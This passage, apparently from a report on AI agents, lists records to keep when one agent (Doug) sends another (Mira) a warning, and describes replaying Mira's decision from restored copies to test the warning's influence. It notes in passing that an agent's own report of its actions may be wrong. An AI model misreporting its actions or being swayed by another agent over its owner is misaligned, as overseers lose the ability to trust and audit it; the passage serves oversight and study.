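- the exact text that the recipient's model received, with times, to show whether the message was in it
- a record of the resulting action from the email server, shop or file system, since an agent's own report may be wrong
- the owner's instructions and any prompts people sent along the way
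- a saved copy of the agent's memory, files and settings, so that someone can run the decision again without the message

With these records, a researcher could test whether Doug's warning changed what Mira did. The researcher would restore copies of Mira from just before the warning, show the warning to half of them, and then send every copy the same request to move a file. A single decision, such as whether to move a file or accept a price, can be replayed without contacting anyone. Longer episodes are harder to replay because websites change and other people and agents may respond differently the second time.
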